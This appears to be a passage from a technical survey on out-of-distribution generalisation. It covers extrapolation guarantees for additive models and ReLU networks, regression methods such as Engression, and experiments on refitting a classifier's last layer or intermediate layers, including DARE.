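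The case of discrete inputs shows why this works. Suppose a score depends on the scanner (A or B) and the stain (1 or 2), and the training data contain A1, A2 and B1 in equal numbers. For an additive model, the remaining combination follows from the others:

$$f(\text{B2})=f(\text{B1})+f(\text{A2})-f(\text{A1}).$$

If the model is slightly wrong on all three training combinations, the errors can add up on B2. In the worst case the squared error there is 9 times the training average, so a typical error of 0.1 could become 0.3. (Dong and Ma's general theorem gives a limit of 12 for this example.)

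If the training data contain only A1 and B2, the model learns nothing reliable about A2. Adding 5 to the effect of scanner A and subtracting 5 from the effect of stain 1 leaves both training scores unchanged but raises the score of A2 by 5. The same problem arises if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, because no picture separates the effect of the animal from that of the ground. So the training data must include each value, and the training combinations must not split into separate blocks with no value in common.

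A split that withholds combinations of input values is the natural test of Dong and Ma's theorem. The designer should check that each individual value still occurs in training and that the remaining combinations form one connected block. A poor score on such a split suggests that the inputs interact or that the model is not additive in effect. The theorem is proved for squared error, so it does not directly bound a classifier's error rate, although the same algebra applies to an additive classifier's scores.

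### Straight lines outside the training range

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study how ordinary networks built from ReLU units predict beyond the training range. These units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Along any straight line away from the origin, the network's predictions approach a linear function, and the difference in slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

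Such networks therefore extrapolate most curved relations incorrectly. If a network has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1 and continues with the slope it had at the edge, it predicts 5 at $x=3$, where the correct value is 9. When a classifier's scores for two classes continue as straight lines with different slopes, the difference between them grows without limit, so the classifier becomes almost certain of its answer far from any training data.

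Xu and colleagues also prove that their two-layer networks learn a linear relation everywhere, given enough data and training inputs that cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the networks extrapolated badly when one input was constant in training or some inputs had only one sign. A linear model needs only enough variation in the inputs to determine each coefficient. So even when the true relation is linear, a result for linear models holds for networks only under a stricter condition on the data.

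One remedy for curved relations is to build the curve into the network's structure or inputs. For example, if a developer supplies $x^2$ as an input, the relation $y = x^2$ becomes linear in that input. The developer must know the form of the relation in advance, which is realistic in physics or for graph algorithms but much less so for photographs. Withholding a variable's extreme values from training and then testing on them shows whether the developer chose the right form.

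### Later conditions, mostly for regression

*Engression* and related methods try to use noise in the data to learn about a function beyond the training range. *Engression* (2023) addresses regression, the prediction of a number, from a single training distribution. It assumes that noise is added to the input before the function $g$ is applied, as in $Y=g(X+\text{noise})$. The noise then sometimes pushes an input at the edge of the training range slightly past it, so the output reveals part of $g$ there. According to *Progression* (2024), which develops another extrapolation method for regression, this framework covers only functions that always rise or always fall. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the approach to inputs that interact, which additive models rule out. None of these results covers classification or shows how to use several training environments.

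Netanyahu et al. (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn some problems of predicting outside the training support into problems of predicting on new combinations. They represent a new input as a training example plus the difference between the two. If the training inputs run from 0 to 10, a new input of 12 is the example 8 plus a difference of 4. Both the example and the difference occur in training, but never together. Their conditions therefore play much the same role as the requirement that combinations be linked in Dong and Ma's theorem.

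*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* covers classification when a few unlabelled examples from the new environment are available. If a change can affect every pixel, the paper's theorem requires the classes to remain clearly distinguishable and the new conditions to be close to the training ones. For example, a cat and a dog should still be recognisable after a moderate change of camera. A separate condition covers changes that affect only some pixels, such as a new background behind the same animal.

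| Result | Proved for | Split that tests its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive models (Dong and Ma) | Regression | Withheld combinations of familiar values |
| ReLU networks (Xu and colleagues) | Regression | Withheld extremes of a variable |
| *Engression* | Regression | Training below a cut-off, with test values just above it and further away |
| *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* | Classification | Changes to the whole image in increasing strength, and separate tests with only the background changed |

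These conditions are easier to check on artificial data than on photographs. A designer can see which scanners and stains occur together, but not whether a network's score is a sum of separate scanner and stain effects, or whether an unfamiliar camera is "close" to the old ones as a theorem defines it. A good score on the matching split is consistent with the theorem's assumptions but doesn't confirm them.

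### Does a linear last layer bridge the gap?

Most neural network classifiers end in a linear layer, so linear theory might apply to that layer alone if the rest of the network has turned pixels into suitable features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested whether ERM learns such features in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze everything except the last layer. They then refitted that layer on examples from all the environments, including the test environment, and measured accuracy on other examples from the test environment.

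Accuracy rose by 10–15% over the best methods of the time. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained entirely on all the environments, though the gap was about 5% in a few cases. Refitting the last layer of a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned worked much less well. The useful features therefore came at least partly from fine-tuning with ERM, not just from having many features to choose from.

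This is strong evidence that the features already contained the information needed in the new environment. But the layer was refitted on labelled examples from that environment, which developers do not have in domain generalisation. The experiment does not show that anyone could find the right coefficients from the training environments alone, which is the problem the linear theorem describes. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. If a hundred independent directions among them were environmental, linear IRM would need more than a hundred training environments, but each DomainBed dataset has only a few.

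Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method for this setting, DARE, which adjusts each environment's features before fitting one linear layer to all of them. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for the average and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and $k$ classes, it solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_e\mathbb E_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every }e.$$

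Multiplying by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives the features the same spread in every environment and removes the correlations between them. The constraint makes the layer give all classes equal probability at each environment's average, so a shift in that average does not affect the prediction. For a new environment, whose covariance is unknown, DARE uses the average of the training adjustments. It matched or beat earlier methods on the same frozen features. Several of those methods also improved when using frozen features and often beat ERM, which suggests that their difficulty came from training the whole network.

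DARE is guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case risk over test environments that may change without limit in directions where the training environments already differ, but only slightly in other directions. This guarantee assumes that the frozen features are a simple transformation of the true underlying ones. The refitting experiment makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it, because a linear layer can be accurate even on features that violate it.

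Later results are less favourable to the last layer. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that relied on a shortcut recovered much of their accuracy on rare groups when the last layer was retrained on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This retraining again had the advantage of data from changed conditions. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) removed that advantage by fitting new linear classifiers only on data from the familiar conditions, and compared the last layer with the best earlier layer.

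| Dataset | Last layer refitted | Best layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces with several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Refitting the last layer on familiar data improved on the original network, but an earlier layer did much better. The paper suggests that the last features are too specialised to the training data. This is consistent with the 2022 experiment, in which the last layer had enough information for a classifier that could learn from the new environment. But when only familiar data are available, the last layer may be the wrong place to apply linear theory. Developers would also have to choose the best layer without knowing how each one scores under the new conditions.

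The kind of pretraining may also matter. *Feature contamination* (2024) compared the features of an ERM network with those of CLIP on the four visual styles of PACS. A linear boundary easily separated the styles in CLIP's features, whereas familiar and unfamiliar styles were mixed in the ERM network's features. A linear layer can in principle ignore style if style occupies its own directions, so results proved for linear models may fit CLIP's features better. However, separate styles do not guarantee that the last layer will ignore them.

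Developers can check how far this applies to their own classifier by extending the mixed-to-test comparison. In the earlier example, accuracy at a new hospital rose from 78% to 84% after full retraining with 300 of its cases. They could instead freeze the network and refit only the last layer on the same training cases. If accuracy reaches 83%, nearly all the recoverable loss comes from the last layer, and a method such as DARE has a chance of recovering some of it without data from the new hospital. If accuracy reaches only 79%, most of the recoverable loss comes from the features, and better coefficients for the last layer will not help much.
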